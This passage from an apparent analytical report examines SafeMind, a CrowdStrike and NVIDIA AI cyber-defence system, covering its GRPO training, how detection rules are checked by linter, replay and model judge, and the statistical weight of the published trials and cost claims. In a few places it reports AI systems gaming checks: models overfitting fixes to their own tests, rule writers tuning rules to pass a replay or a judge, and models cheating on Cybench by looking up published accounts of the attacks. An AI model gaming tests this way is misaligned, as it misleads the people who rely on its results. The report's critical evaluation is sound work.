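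This reward addresses the main weakness of the earlier query-writing model, whose queries usually ran but often did not do what was requested. That model's results were compared with those of reference queries, but only to evaluate it after training. The new system uses this kind of comparison during training.

### Group relative policy optimization

The training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, to adjust the model's weights based on the rewards. NVIDIA names the method but doesn't give its settings.

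The model answers the same request several times. Its answers differ because it chooses tokens partly at random. The method then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of the group, which is known as its advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, m is the mean reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.

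If four queries score 0, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The advantages are about −1.61, 0, 0.55 and 1.06. Training makes the model less likely to produce the first query and more likely to produce the last two, especially the one that scored 0.83. The query that scored 0.5 has no direct effect because its score equals the mean.

To prevent a few lucky answers from changing the model too much, the method limits each update. For every token in an answer, training tries to increase this quantity:

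min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The ratio ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. "Clip" means replacing any value outside the given range with the nearest limit. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, a token in the best query contributes 1.06 before the update and 1.27 once its probability has risen by 20%, and raising the probability further adds nothing. Many versions also subtract a penalty if the model moves too far from where it started.

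Older methods often train a second model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a lot of memory with a model as large as Super. But the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If a request is so hard that all four queries get zero, for example, none of them is better than average. This is one reason to fine-tune on worked examples first, so that the model succeeds at least some of the time.

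### What the reward cannot teach

The reward measures agreement with the reference query, even if that query is flawed. Suppose an attack leaves 50 events in the logs and the reference query finds only 40 of them. A model's query that finds exactly those 50 events would score about 0.89, while a copy of the reference would score 1, so training would favor the worse query. NVIDIA does not say who wrote the reference queries or how anyone checked them.

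F1 is also calculated from events, whereas a security team mostly cares about alerts. A rule that matches one of the reference query's 40 events, with no false matches, scores about 0.05, even though one event may be enough to reveal the intruder. A rule that matches all 40 plus 10 harmless events scores 0.89. If those harmless events are common on a real network, the rule could produce hundreds of false alarms a day.

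The synthetic logs create a similar problem. One query may search for a malicious program by its file name, and another by its behavior. If the program has the same file name in all the logs, both queries can get full marks, but the first stops working as soon as an attacker renames the file.

This training cannot teach the system which attack steps need a rule, because in NVIDIA's trial Ultra did that planning and the reward applied only to the queries Super wrote.

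### What is known about Red Tempest

It is uncertain whether Red Tempest, the offensive model, is based on Nemotron. CrowdStrike says in its launch release that it builds "the models" using Nemotron, without excluding either one. SiliconANGLE's report from the conference says that both models are post-trained on Nemotron. But NVIDIA's launch post says this only of the defensive model, Blue Solano, and Montenegro also names Nemotron as the base of Blue Solano alone.

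These statements are compatible, since NVIDIA may have left Red Tempest out. CrowdStrike builds the models and should know what they are based on, so Red Tempest probably comes from Nemotron. But neither company has said which version it comes from or published its size or training stages.

CrowdStrike also does not make clear what the name "Red Tempest" refers to. Its lab's page lists Red Tempest as one of its "CrowdStrike-trained, frontier-class models" but elsewhere calls it a "red team agent harness". The page describes the code-review service as one combination of a model and a harness, so the name may cover several combinations.

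A harness can greatly change a model's results. CrowdStrike reported in July that when it used frontier models to look for vulnerabilities in a generic way, almost 80% of the findings were false. With its own harness and the same class of models, the figure fell to about 20%. If Red Tempest turns out to be good at reviewing code, much of that performance could be due to the harness rather than to any special training of the model.

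Richardson talked about training offensive models but did not describe the method, so the following is only a guess. Reinforcement learning suits offensive work because a program can check whether an agent reached the files it was after. An agent could also earn partial credit for reaching the milestones in NVIDIA's trial. CrowdStrike's incident records would be useful too, since they describe what real intruders did.

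The lab plans to publish benchmarking and validation work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Frontier AI research moves into cyber defense as attackers gain speed* (2026). To show what training added to Red Tempest, CrowdStrike would have to compare it with its base model in the same harness.

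## How detection rules are written and checked

### What makes a rule good

A good detection rule runs without error, fires on the behavior it describes, and doesn't fire on anything else. Software can check in seconds whether a rule runs, but it is much harder to predict whether the rule will catch future attacks or how often it will fire on normal activity.

A detection rule must catch a behavior even when it differs from the recorded example, since the next intruder may use a renamed tool or a different server. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes this work as turning adversary behavior into "durable detections". It also says the results are hard to benchmark because they have no clear yes-or-no outcome, unlike a model's search for a vulnerability.

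A rule must also be neither too narrow nor too broad. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) measures this for the email-security company Sublime Security. Its scoring system treats exact matches on addresses, domains and file fingerprints as brittle, because attackers can easily change these details. Behavioral clues, such as a sender the recipient's company rarely hears from, count as robust. For accuracy, the system averages the share of flagged emails that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and missed by every other rule. It leaves out missed attacks because nobody knows how many there were.

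NVIDIA called the best rules in its trial "gold". A gold rule had to catch at least one new attack and raise no alerts on the available test traffic. A reviewer also had to agree that it described behavior, combined several separate pieces of evidence (such as an unusual login) and contained no names or addresses from the test network.

### Fields, evidence and the rule writer

The defensive harness uses six mechanisms to turn a recorded attack into an acceptable rule. The first is a schema knowledge base, a reference tool that lists the fields Falcon's sensors record and the query syntax its search engine accepts. Language models tend to invent plausible field names, and looking up the real ones prevents this. But the agent can still pick the wrong real field, such as the account that owns a program when the rule needs the account that started it.

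In *CTI-REALM*, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave similar lookup tools to 16 configurations of Anthropic and OpenAI models and had them write rules for attacks that Microsoft had staged on its own systems. Every configuration did well at finding the right tables of data, scoring between 0.78 and 0.88 out of 1, but the quality of the finished rules varied far more. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6, earned only 57% of the available marks for its rules, and the weakest earned 28%. Newer models would probably do better.

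The next mechanism, telemetry grounding, ties the agent's work to the trace and telemetry of the attack. This reduces invented connections, such as a claim that the intruder got a password from an email that didn't exist. It doesn't stop the agent from relying on a real but irrelevant detail. If the attack created a temporary file with a random name, a rule that looks for that name would be grounded in the telemetry but useless for detecting later attacks.

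*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a system that attacks small test applications and writes detection rules from recordings of the attacks. The paper measures each rule's grounding, which is the share of its web addresses, commands and file paths that appear word for word in the recording. Shaikh notes that a high score shows that the model did not make the values up, but not that the rule detects attacks. For example, a rule that matches only a random file name from the recording would get a perfect score.

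Connecting events across several logs is harder still. In the Microsoft test, the average score was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines, many of which were simple attacks, and 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, which were all complex and left evidence in several places.

A specialized model, the post-trained Nemotron 3 Super, then writes the rule. Specialized training reduces the mistakes a general model makes in an unfamiliar query language, and even a small model can gain a lot from it. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on examples from 3,635 rules in Sigma, an open rule format that many security products can translate. The model's average score on 188 new tasks rose from 4.61 to 8.17 out of 10, slightly ahead of the best general-purpose model at 7.88. The tasks included hints, such as field names and sample values from the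 correct rule, so they were easier than writing a rule starting from an attack.

A specialized writer can still produce a valid rule with the wrong logic, as general models do. One Sigma task was to write a rule that catches people using curl, a download tool, to read files on their own machine. The best general model wrote a rule that looked for the right kind of file address but didn't check for curl, so it would fire on any program that used such an address. The rule got full marks for syntax and fields, but 4 out of 10 for selectivity.

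*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap when human experts reviewed rules that open models had written for Snort, a system that monitors network traffic. The best models produced valid rules more than 85% of the time, but the ten experts considered only 37.5% of the rules they reviewed correct and fit to deploy, even though the researchers had already removed rules with hallucinations. The experts' main complaint was that the rules were not specific enough. All the models were smaller than Nemotron 3 Super, and none had special training for the task.

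### Linting, replay and review

A linter is a program that checks code without running it. The harness's linter rejects rules that contain syntax errors or unsupported fields, or that are tied to a particular internet address, host, user or subnet (a block of addresses). It returns advice on rewriting the rule around behavior. In the Snort study, similar automatic feedback from a syntax checker raised the share of valid rules from Llama 3.3 70B from about 22% on the first attempt to 87%, the highest of any model compared.

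A linter finds only the patterns it was programmed to find. The name of the attacker's script or an odd port number can tie a rule to one attack as firmly as an address does. The ban on fixed names is also a problem for the few good rules that need them. For example, a company that plants a decoy account wants an alert whenever anybody logs in to it.

Replay, the backtest described earlier, rejects any rule that finds nothing in the recorded attack, so it can catch mistakes that a careful reader misses. *RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes two rules for detecting an intruder who creates a login profile in Amazon's cloud and then uses it. The rule from plain GPT-4o counts both kinds of event without checking that the login came after the profile was created. The rule from the paper's own agent links the two events within five minutes, and the paper presents it as the better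 rule after an expert review. As printed, however, the agent's rule also requires a single record to be both a profile creation and a login. No record can be both, so the rule would never fire, and a replay would have shown this.

Replaying an attack does not reveal whether a rule is too broad. If the attack included a login, a rule that fires on every login passes. Checking for false alarms takes more ordinary activity than most tests include. Shaikh ran 392 generated Snort rules against 1,000 synthetic harmless web requests, and 93.4% of the rules never fired. But a rule that fires on 0.3% of harmless requests has about a 5% chance of never firing in a test of that size. On a site with a million such requests a day, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms daily.

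In the last check, a separate model, the judge, reviews the rule in a fresh context, without the writer's long record of failed attempts and justifications. It assesses how robust the rule is and whether it matches the intended behavior and makes sensible use of several signals. A good judge will flag a valid, matching rule that depends entirely on a file name, but it will probably miss a mistake that it would have made itself.

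### One rule from draft to acceptance

Suppose the red agent logs in remotely to a server called BUILD-07, packs a folder of designs into a compressed archive, and uploads the archive to an outside machine at the address 203.0.113.50. The blue agent's first draft matches this attack and no other:

```
ALERT when
    the machine is BUILD-07
    and a program sends data to 203.0.113.50
```

The linter rejects it for naming a host and an address, and advises the agent to describe what the intruder did. The agent tries again:

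```
ALERT when, on any one machine,
    a program creates a compressed archive
    and within 10 minutes
    a program sends data outside the company
```

The linter accepts this version. In the recording, the upload started four minutes after the archive appeared, so the replay finds a match. The judge objects that employees compress files and send them to customers all day, and asks for a second signal. The agent goes back to the telemetry and notices that the intruder's account had not used this server before:

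```
ALERT when, on any one machine,
    an account logs in remotely for the first time in 30 days
    and, during that login session,
    a program creates a compressed archive
    and within 10 minutes
    a program sends data outside the company
```

The new rule goes through the linter and the replay again, and the judge accepts it.

The revised rule is much better than the first draft, but it still has two weaknesses. The 10-minute limit is a guess based on one attack, and an intruder who waits 15 minutes before uploading will escape detection. The second signal may also be misleading in the test. If the digital twin is only a week old, every account there is logging in for the first time in 30 days, so the signal excludes nothing. On the real network it would exclude a lot, including an intruder using the stolen account of an engineer who logs in to the server every day. A judge might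 question the time limit just by reading the rule, but it would need to know the twin's age to spot the login problem.

### Why replay rewards overfitting

A rule overfits when it passes the replay by matching an incidental detail of one attack. For example, a rule that matches the archive's name passes just as well as one that matches the upload, which no thief can avoid. When a rule fails, the easiest fix is often to copy more details from the recording, which can make the rule overfit.

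In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues measured a similar problem in programming. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, fix software bugs and write tests for the fixes. Of the 229 fixes that passed the model's own tests, 50 (22%) failed tests the researchers had kept hidden. The researchers then let the model revise, in a loop, the fixes that had failed its own tests. Another 22 fixes then passed those tests, but 14 of them (64%) failed the hidden ones. The model had already found these bugs difficult, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a detection rule that needed several corrections to pass its replay probably deserves more suspicion than one that passed the first time.

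AI-written detection rules for email can be narrow. Sublime Security researchers gave their AI agent a single malicious email, asked it for a rule, and compared the result with a human expert's rule for the same kind of attack. For one scam that arrives as a PDF, the human rule caught 756 malicious emails and the AI rule caught 31. Across all 11 attacks with published results, the human rules caught 3,345 and the AI rules caught 740, though on some attacks the AI rules caught nearly as many. The AI rules also raised fewer false alarms, 16 compared with 66. The comparison favors the humans because they had seen many examples of each attack.

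The AI and human rules got almost the same brittleness scores. For the PDF scam, the AI rule scored 69.8 out of 100 and the human rule 68.3, although the human rule caught 24 times as many emails. The score is based on the rule's text, which did not show this difference in coverage.

A detection rule may match only the recordings it was written from. Running the rule against new attacks reveals this problem, which is why NVIDIA followed the replay with live-fire tests. It would take less work to record the same attack several times with different seeds and withhold some of the recordings from the rule writer. An overly narrow rule would fail on the withheld recordings before anyone deployed it.

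### When the judge shares the writer's mistakes

NVIDIA does not name the model that acts as judge inside the harness. The judge could be a second copy of the planner or the rule writer, since a copy would also fit the descriptions "separate" and "fresh context".

Having a model review work in a new session helps a little. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had a model review them under different conditions. Scores were low in every condition. The model's F1 score was 28.6% when it reviewed in a new session and 21.7% when it reviewed twice in the session that had produced the work. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the new session.

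Starting the judge afresh keeps the writer's reasoning out of its input, but doesn't remove assumptions that both models learned in training. If both wrongly treat a command as one that only administrators use, the writer will base a rule on that error and the judge will approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it shares the error. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks down correct answers that it would have got wrong.

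Using a judge from another company reduces the problem less than one might hope. A research summary in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies. Adding judges has limited value for the same reason. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth, where *r* is the correlation:

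n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.66 and 0.97, for juries drawn from a single model family. At 0.97, ten judges are equivalent to barely more than one independent judge. Mixing families did not make the errors independent when all the judges had the same instructions.

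The studies of AI-written rules also rely on model judges, so their scores need some caution. The judge in the *Sigma-Hunter* study, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models being compared, although it ranked itself behind both of the specialized models. Wang and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and a human expert (0.85, where 1 is perfect). But they had already adjusted the judge's instructions with an expert, and they measured only whether the judge and the expert preferred the same system's rule, so a judge can score well and still accept a bad rule when it has no other rule to compare it with.

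A rule writer that keeps revising in response to feedback may find a rule that passes the judge without being any better at catching intruders, just as it can overfit to a recording. SafeMind's judge sends its objections back to the writer. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which a validator criticizes each draft until one passes.

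Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's accuracy on a small set of trusted examples before relying on it. For SafeMind, detection engineers could mix rules with known flaws into the judge's queue, including some that passed replay but then missed a new attack, and count how many the judge rejects. NVIDIA does not report such a test.

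## What the published tests show

The published evidence on SafeMind's defensive work comes from NVIDIA and CrowdStrike. NVIDIA describes a trial in the simulated network and gives counts of rules and attacks, so readers can check what the results support. CrowdStrike makes broader claims about detection, speed and cost, but in its launch release it gives only three numbers and doesn't explain how it arrived at them.

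### The backtest

NVIDIA first ran Nemotron 3 Ultra in a default harness. Over eight sessions with different seeds, an average of 16.5% of the generated rules matched the recorded attack. NVIDIA then used the tuned harness, with its field lookups and checks, and kept Ultra as the planner while the post-trained Nemotron 3 Super wrote the rules. The average over six sessions was 41.9%, about 2.5 times as high.

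NVIDIA acknowledges that the harness and the models changed together, so the gain belongs to the whole system. Separating their effects would have required at least one more configuration, such as the tuned harness with plain Ultra writing the rules. If that configuration had reached 40%, the special training of Super would have added about two points. If it had reached 20%, the training would account for most of the gain. *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security 'Sustainable'* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Kurtz as saying at the launch that the harness "really is the 10X factor" in getting more results at the lowest cost, but the trial can't confirm or refute that.

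Part of the gain may also come from the tuned harness's replay check. This check is essentially the backtest, so the tuned system could detect that a rule had failed and try again. NVIDIA lists validation among its additions, which suggests that the default harness had no such check. It is also unclear whether the "generated" rules include rejected drafts. If they do, 41.9% understates how often the system ends up with a rule that matches. Otherwise, more than half of the finished rules missed the attack they were meant to catch.

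NVIDIA published the averages but not the results of each session. If all six tuned sessions beat all eight default ones, the improvement would be hard to doubt, because chance would produce that ordering only once in 3,003 times. The evidence would be much weaker if one or two excellent sessions pulled up the average.

### The live-fire test

Matching a recording is an easy test, so NVIDIA also deployed the rules that had passed the backtest, unchanged, and ran eight new attacks from the same family of scenarios. It compared the tuned open system with an unnamed "frontier system". A third-party model, also unnamed, judged whether each match reflected the attack behavior.

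| | Open system | Frontier system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules deployed | 11 | 35 |
| Rules that caught at least one new attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Average catches per rule | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Successful rules that stayed quiet on test traffic | 4 | 9 |
| Attacks those quiet rules covered | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| "Gold" rules | 3 | 0 |

NVIDIA emphasizes that a larger share of the open system's rules worked. This matters to the engineers who maintain the rules, because 25 of the frontier system's rules caught nothing, compared with six of the open system's. But a company mainly wants to know which attacks will raise an alert, and the two systems were almost equal on that measure. The frontier system's quiet rules missed one of the eight attacks.

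The comparison also leaves out all the rules that failed the backtest. If about 42% of the open system's rules pass the backtest and 45% of those catch a new attack, roughly 19% of all the rules it generates catch a new attack. NVIDIA doesn't give the frontier system's backtest pass rate. If it were two-thirds, the same share of that system's rules would catch a new attack.

The averages of 2.6 and 1.1 are ambiguous too. If they cover only the rules that fired, the five open rules made 13 catches and the ten frontier rules made 11. If they cover every deployed rule, the totals are roughly 29 and 39, so the frontier system made more catches.

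### How much 11 rules can show

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability that chance would produce a gap as large as 5 of 11 against 10 of 35 if the two systems were equally good at writing rules that work on new attacks.

In total, 15 of the 46 rules fired and 31 did not. If luck alone decided which ones, the probability that exactly *k* of the 15 would belong to the open system's 11 is:

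P(k) = C(15, k) × C(31, 11 − k) / C(46, 11)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the actual result, *k* = 5, the formula gives about 0.17. The probabilities of all results no more likely than this one, in either direction, add up to about 0.46. Two equally good systems would therefore differ by at least this much nearly half the time.

The test was too small to show whether the systems are equally good. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for the success rate is 21% to 72% for the open system and 16% to 45% for the frontier system. If the true rates were 45% and 29%, NVIDIA would have needed about 125 rules from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

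Catching all eight attacks is similarly weak evidence. A set of rules that catches only 69% of such attacks would catch eight in a row about 5% of the time. Three of the eight runs also included harness failures. Both systems presumably faced the same eight attacks, so the failures probably didn't favor either one, but an attack that fails partway may give a rule fewer steps to match.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each rule as a separate trial. Rules from one session share a recording and the planner's analysis of it, so they may all fail if that analysis is wrong, and several may succeed if it identifies a behavior that every attack in the family shares. NVIDIA doesn't report how many sessions produced the 11 and 35 rules, so it's unclear how much wider the intervals should be.

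### Three gold rules against none

The difference in gold rules looks much stronger. A gold rule detected a new attack, raised no alerts on the test traffic and passed a review checking that it targeted behavior, combined multiple signals and didn't rely on fixed names or addresses. The frontier system produced no gold rules, while the open system produced three, which alone covered all eight attacks.

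If any three of the 46 rules were equally likely to be gold, the chance that all three would come from the open system is:

(11/46) × (10/45) × (9/44) ≈ 0.011

This p-value also comes from Fisher's test and would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But shared sessions are a more serious problem here because there are so few gold rules. Suppose each system had six sessions and all three gold rules came from one session. The comparison would then be one successful session in six against none in six, which is no evidence of a difference.

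The whole gap also arose in the final review. Three of the open system's four successful, quiet rules passed it, while all nine of the frontier system's failed. NVIDIA doesn't report which requirement each rule failed. An engineer may need only a minute to fix a rule that names a particular server, but may have to replace one built on a single weak signal.

The linter and judge in the open system's harness enforce nearly the same criteria as this review, so they helped the open system meet the gold standard. The frontier system may not have had such help, and the open system's better result may mostly reflect that difference. The criteria are still sensible, because they cover something the attacks could not test. A rule tied to one server could pass every live-fire run in the twin, where that server is always present, and be useless on another network.

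NVIDIA calls the review independent but doesn't say who or what carried it out. It would also help to know whether the reviewer knew which system had written each rule, and whether NVIDIA chose the gold criteria before seeing the rules.

### Did the frontier system have the same harness?

NVIDIA calls its competitor "the complete frontier system", which suggests a model with its own harness. NVIDIA says all configurations used the same simulated network, but does not say whether they also used the same linter, replay, judge or guidance from CrowdStrike's engineers.

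The results suggest that the two systems didn't use the same linter and judge. If they had, the linter and judge should have sent back most of the frontier system's unsuitable rules before deployment, and its nine best rules would have been unlikely to all fail a review based on similar criteria. The frontier system also deployed more rules, 35 against 11, which fits a system with fewer filters. But it may have had more sessions, or its judge may have been more lenient than the final reviewer.

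If the harnesses differed, the trial compared two complete products and can't show that a post-trained Nemotron writes better rules than a frontier model. CrowdStrike says its harnesses work with frontier models, so it could fairly easily test both models in the same harness. Someone choosing a model for SafeMind would need that result more than the published one.

NVIDIA describes the findings as "a directional system-level case study, not a general benchmark". It notes that the trial covered a single family of scenarios, so nobody has tested whether the result holds for other kinds of attack. It also notes that the trial included so little normal traffic that the quiet rules might still raise false alarms on a working network. The trial does show that the open system can write rules that catch attacks it has not seen before, but it is much less certain that the open system is better than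 the frontier system.

### CrowdStrike's launch figures

In its launch release, CrowdStrike said that SafeMind had a 29% higher detection rate than "leading frontier models and open-source baselines", completed remediation six times faster and cut the cost of detection and remediation by 99%. It did not name the baselines or give the number of tests or the method, so nobody outside the company can reproduce these figures. It is also unclear what the 29% figure means.

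"29% higher" could be a relative increase, which multiplies the old rate by 1.29, or an absolute increase of 29 percentage points. The difference depends on the baseline:

| Baseline's detection rate | SafeMind's, if relative | SafeMind's, if absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.8% | 49% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 79% |
| 70% | 90.3% | 99% |

If the baseline were 20%, SafeMind would miss about three-quarters of the attacks on the first reading and half on the second. "Detection rate" may also mean the share of attacks that raise an alert, the share of attack steps that raise one, or the share of rules that work.

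The figure doesn't seem to come from NVIDIA's trial. The open system's share of successful rules there was 17 points higher than the frontier system's, or 59% higher in relative terms, and its coverage of attacks was 14% higher in relative terms. The number 29 does appear in the trial, but as the percentage of the frontier system's rules that caught a new attack, which is unrelated to SafeMind's claimed advantage.

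The meaning of the speed claim depends on when timing starts and stops. "End-to-end remediation" might run from the first alert to a confirmed fix on a live network, or from the discovery of a gap to a finished rule in a test. On a live network, people usually account for much of the time. If a fix takes 24 hours, with one hour of AI work and 23 hours of staff approval and scheduling, making the AI six times faster saves 50 minutes and makes the whole process only about 4% faster. For the whole process to become six times faster, SafeMind would also have to remove most of the waiting, or the test would have to exclude it. CrowdStrike compared SafeMind with other models, so the claim doesn't establish how much faster it is than a human team.

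### The two cost figures

In its technical account, NVIDIA reports CrowdStrike's finding that the Blue Solano model was 13% more accurate than the best proprietary frontier model in internal tests, at 97% lower cost. In its launch post, NVIDIA says that Blue Solano was more accurate than leading frontier models in internal tests, at 99% lower cost.

A 97% saving leaves a cost three times as high as a 99% saving does. If a task costs $10 with a frontier model, the first brings it down to 30 cents and the second to 10 cents. The two figures could both be true if they come from different tasks or from comparisons with models at different prices. According to Alspach, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Cyber models are known among security experts as especially expensive, and a comparison with them would produce a bigger saving than one with a cheaper model. NVIDIA doesn't explain the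 difference.

CrowdStrike claims 99% for SafeMind as a whole, which makes the figure harder to reconcile with the lower one for Blue Solano. In the trial, the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra did the planning and had to read the attack records, which adds to the cost of the complete system. "13% more accurate" is as ambiguous as "29% higher". If a frontier model is right 60% of the time, it could mean 67.8% (a relative increase) or 73% (an increase of 13 percentage points).

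On its lab page in late November, CrowdStrike claimed that Blue Solano had "greater accuracy, speed, and cost efficiency" than the general-purpose models it had tested. It gave no percentages and still did not name those models.

### Why a specialized model can cost less

A saving of 97% or more is plausible for a narrow task, because several smaller savings multiply. The cost of a finished task is roughly:

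tokens per attempt × price per token / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a frontier model uses 50,000 tokens per attempt at $20 per million tokens and succeeds half the time. Each success costs $2. A specialized model that uses 20,000 tokens per attempt at $1 per million and succeeds 80% of the time costs 2.5 cents per success, almost 99% less. These prices are invented, but using fewer tokens, paying less per token and succeeding more often each lower the cost per success.

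The price per token falls because Super's mixture-of-experts design needs little computation for each token. A company that runs an open model also pays no fee to the model's developer. Training can reduce the number of tokens too, since the model no longer needs long instructions or long deliberation on familiar problems. When CrowdStrike trained a model to sort alerts, its average answer shrank from 426 tokens to under 300 during reinforcement learning, while its accuracy rose (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*).

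But the owner of a specialized model has to pay for training, testing and computers that cost money even when idle. If those costs came to $5 million and the model saved 99 cents per task, it would need about five million tasks to break even. Few companies have that much work for one model, but CrowdStrike, with its millions of leads a day, could reach that number quickly.

Two of CrowdStrike's partners made a similar argument to Alspach the day after the launch. Chris Ebley, chief technology officer of the security firm Blackwood, said most companies selling AI for security operations build harnesses around premium frontier models, so their bills grow with every new customer. A startup that covers those bills with investors' money may run out. Ebley thinks CrowdStrike is in a better position because it can afford to develop its own models. Jordan Hildebrand of World Wide Technology said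 analysts shouldn't have to think about how many tokens a search uses, and that cheaper models could bring advanced defense to organizations that aren't rich.

Both firms sell CrowdStrike's products. Their reasoning about costs is sound, but lower costs for CrowdStrike will help smaller organizations only if the company also lowers its prices, and the launch release doesn't mention prices.

### A CrowdStrike test with a published method

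The alert-sorting study supports a similar claim, that a small specialized model can beat large general ones, and gives enough detail to check it. Khanna and colleagues, all at CrowdStrike, trained Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, to decide whether an alert was malicious or harmless. Human analysts had already labeled the alerts, which came from Windows computers. The team trained the model on 388,336 alerts from eight weeks, adjusted it on alerts from the next two weeks and tested it on 42,686 alerts from the following week.

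The trained model was right 82.6% of the time. On a sample of 1,000 test alerts, five models without this training scored between 54.8% and 66.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 66.6%, followed by the untrained Nano at 65.8%, while the much larger Nemotron 3 Super scored 62.1%. Opus recognized only 47% of the malicious alerts, but it was right 96% of the time when it called an alert malicious.

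This is good evidence that general ability doesn't automatically carry over to a specialized security task. But such comparisons can depend heavily on the prompt. In an early experiment, software that searched for better instructions found a prompt full of numerical thresholds that raised the untrained Nano's accuracy to 87.5% on the validation data, closing almost the whole gap with the fully trained model, which reached 87.7%. The researchers rejected the prompt, probably rightly, because its rules were brittle and its explanations were useless to analysts. The paper reports no test of Claude with a similar prompt.

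The results also got worse on new data. The researchers chose a confidence threshold at which 98% of the alerts the system called harmless were harmless, because analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically at that level. In the test week, that figure fell to 90.8%, so about one in 11 automatically closed alerts would have been malicious, instead of one in 50.

CrowdStrike's blog post about the study, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, leaves this out. It says that the new system can safely close 64.8% of harmless alerts, compared with 21.8% for a simpler model that gives no reasoning, and labels both results as having 98% precision. The simpler model did stay at 98.3% in the test. At a looser threshold, it caught 75.6% of harmless alerts with 89.2% precision, so at roughly equal precision it was at least as good as the new system at closing them. The new system was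 better at identifying malicious alerts, finding 53.0% with about 99% precision, against 34.7% for the simpler model.

The paper includes its full tables, so readers can find these problems. Nobody outside the company can check whether SafeMind's 29% figure has similar ones.

### CrowdStrike's standards for evaluation

CrowdStrike's *Benchmaxxing* (2026), published 13 days before SafeMind's launch, criticizes companies that tune their products to a benchmark. It warns that published scores tend to come from unusually good runs, that averages can hide the cases where a system fails badly, and that benchmarks rarely report the harm caused by mistakes. It cites work by Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike later agreed to buy, showing that more than a third of the passes on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, involved cheating. For example, some models had looked up published accounts of the attacks.

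CrowdStrike says it keeps the people who develop its tests separate from those who build its products. It also says it repeats tests many times to measure "the full error distribution" and records cost and delay as well as success. In a post earlier in August, CrowdStrike said tests should cover the work defenders actually do, use real telemetry and suit the customer.

NVIDIA's trial meets several of these standards. Its agents wrote detection rules, which is real defensive work, and tested them on sensor records in a network modeled on a particular company's. The launch figures include cost and speed, as CrowdStrike recommends, but not the spread of results, the false alarms or the kinds of attack SafeMind missed. CrowdStrike may well have measured all of these internally.

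CrowdStrike has a reasonable argument for keeping some tests private. Models can learn the answers to public questions, and attackers can study a public test to see what defenders overlook. But it could keep its questions secret and still name the models it compared, give the number of runs and publish the range of scores.

### CyberSOCEval and outside tests

CrowdStrike already has a public benchmark that it could use. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Meta and CrowdStrike, tested general-purpose models on two kinds of defensive work. In 609 questions, the models had to interpret records of malicious software running in an isolated environment. Another 588 questions were about 45 reports on attackers and their methods. A question could have several correct options, and a model got credit only if it chose all of them and no others.

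The models scored between 23% and 34% on the first set and between 43% and 53% on the second, far above the 0.6% and 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that reason at length before answering did not gain as much from it as they do in mathematics and programming, which Deason and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of training in security analysis. This supports CrowdStrike's case for specialized models. However, the study predates GPT-5 and Claude 4, so its scores are now old.

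CyberSOCEval uses multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure how well Blue Solano writes detection rules, which is its main job. Meta's Llama models drafted the questions, which may give Llama models an advantage. But each set has about 600 questions, so a score of 30% has a margin of error of less than four points, compared with about 25 points for the open system's 11 rules in NVIDIA's trial. CrowdStrike's launch release and lab page give no CyberSOCEval score for either SafeMind model.

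Publishing the benchmark allowed Microsoft researchers to find a bug in the code for the malware questions, and Deason and colleagues corrected their results in October 2025.

No outside laboratory appears to have published a test of SafeMind between its launch and early December 2026. CrowdStrike was one of the 11 companies that took part in the 2025 round of ATT&CK Evaluations, run by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. MITRE tests security products against imitations of real attacks and publishes the results without ranking the companies. That round predates SafeMind, so its results cover only CrowdStrike's earlier technology. A similar test with SafeMind switched on and then off would measure what the new models add to Falcon.

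## Earlier systems that combine automated attack and defense

CrowdStrike's launch release called SafeMind "Cybersecurity's First Agentic System Built for Defenders". This can't be literally true, because a year earlier CrowdStrike (2025) had announced seven AI agents for security staff and "the industry's first agentic threat intelligence system". At the launch, Kurtz made the narrower claim that SafeMind was the "first complete agentic system" in cybersecurity, according to NVIDIA. He also said that no one had built frontier models or a harness specifically for defenders before.

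"Complete" presumably means that one system both attacks and defends. Engineers have been building automated systems that do both for about ten years, at first without language models.

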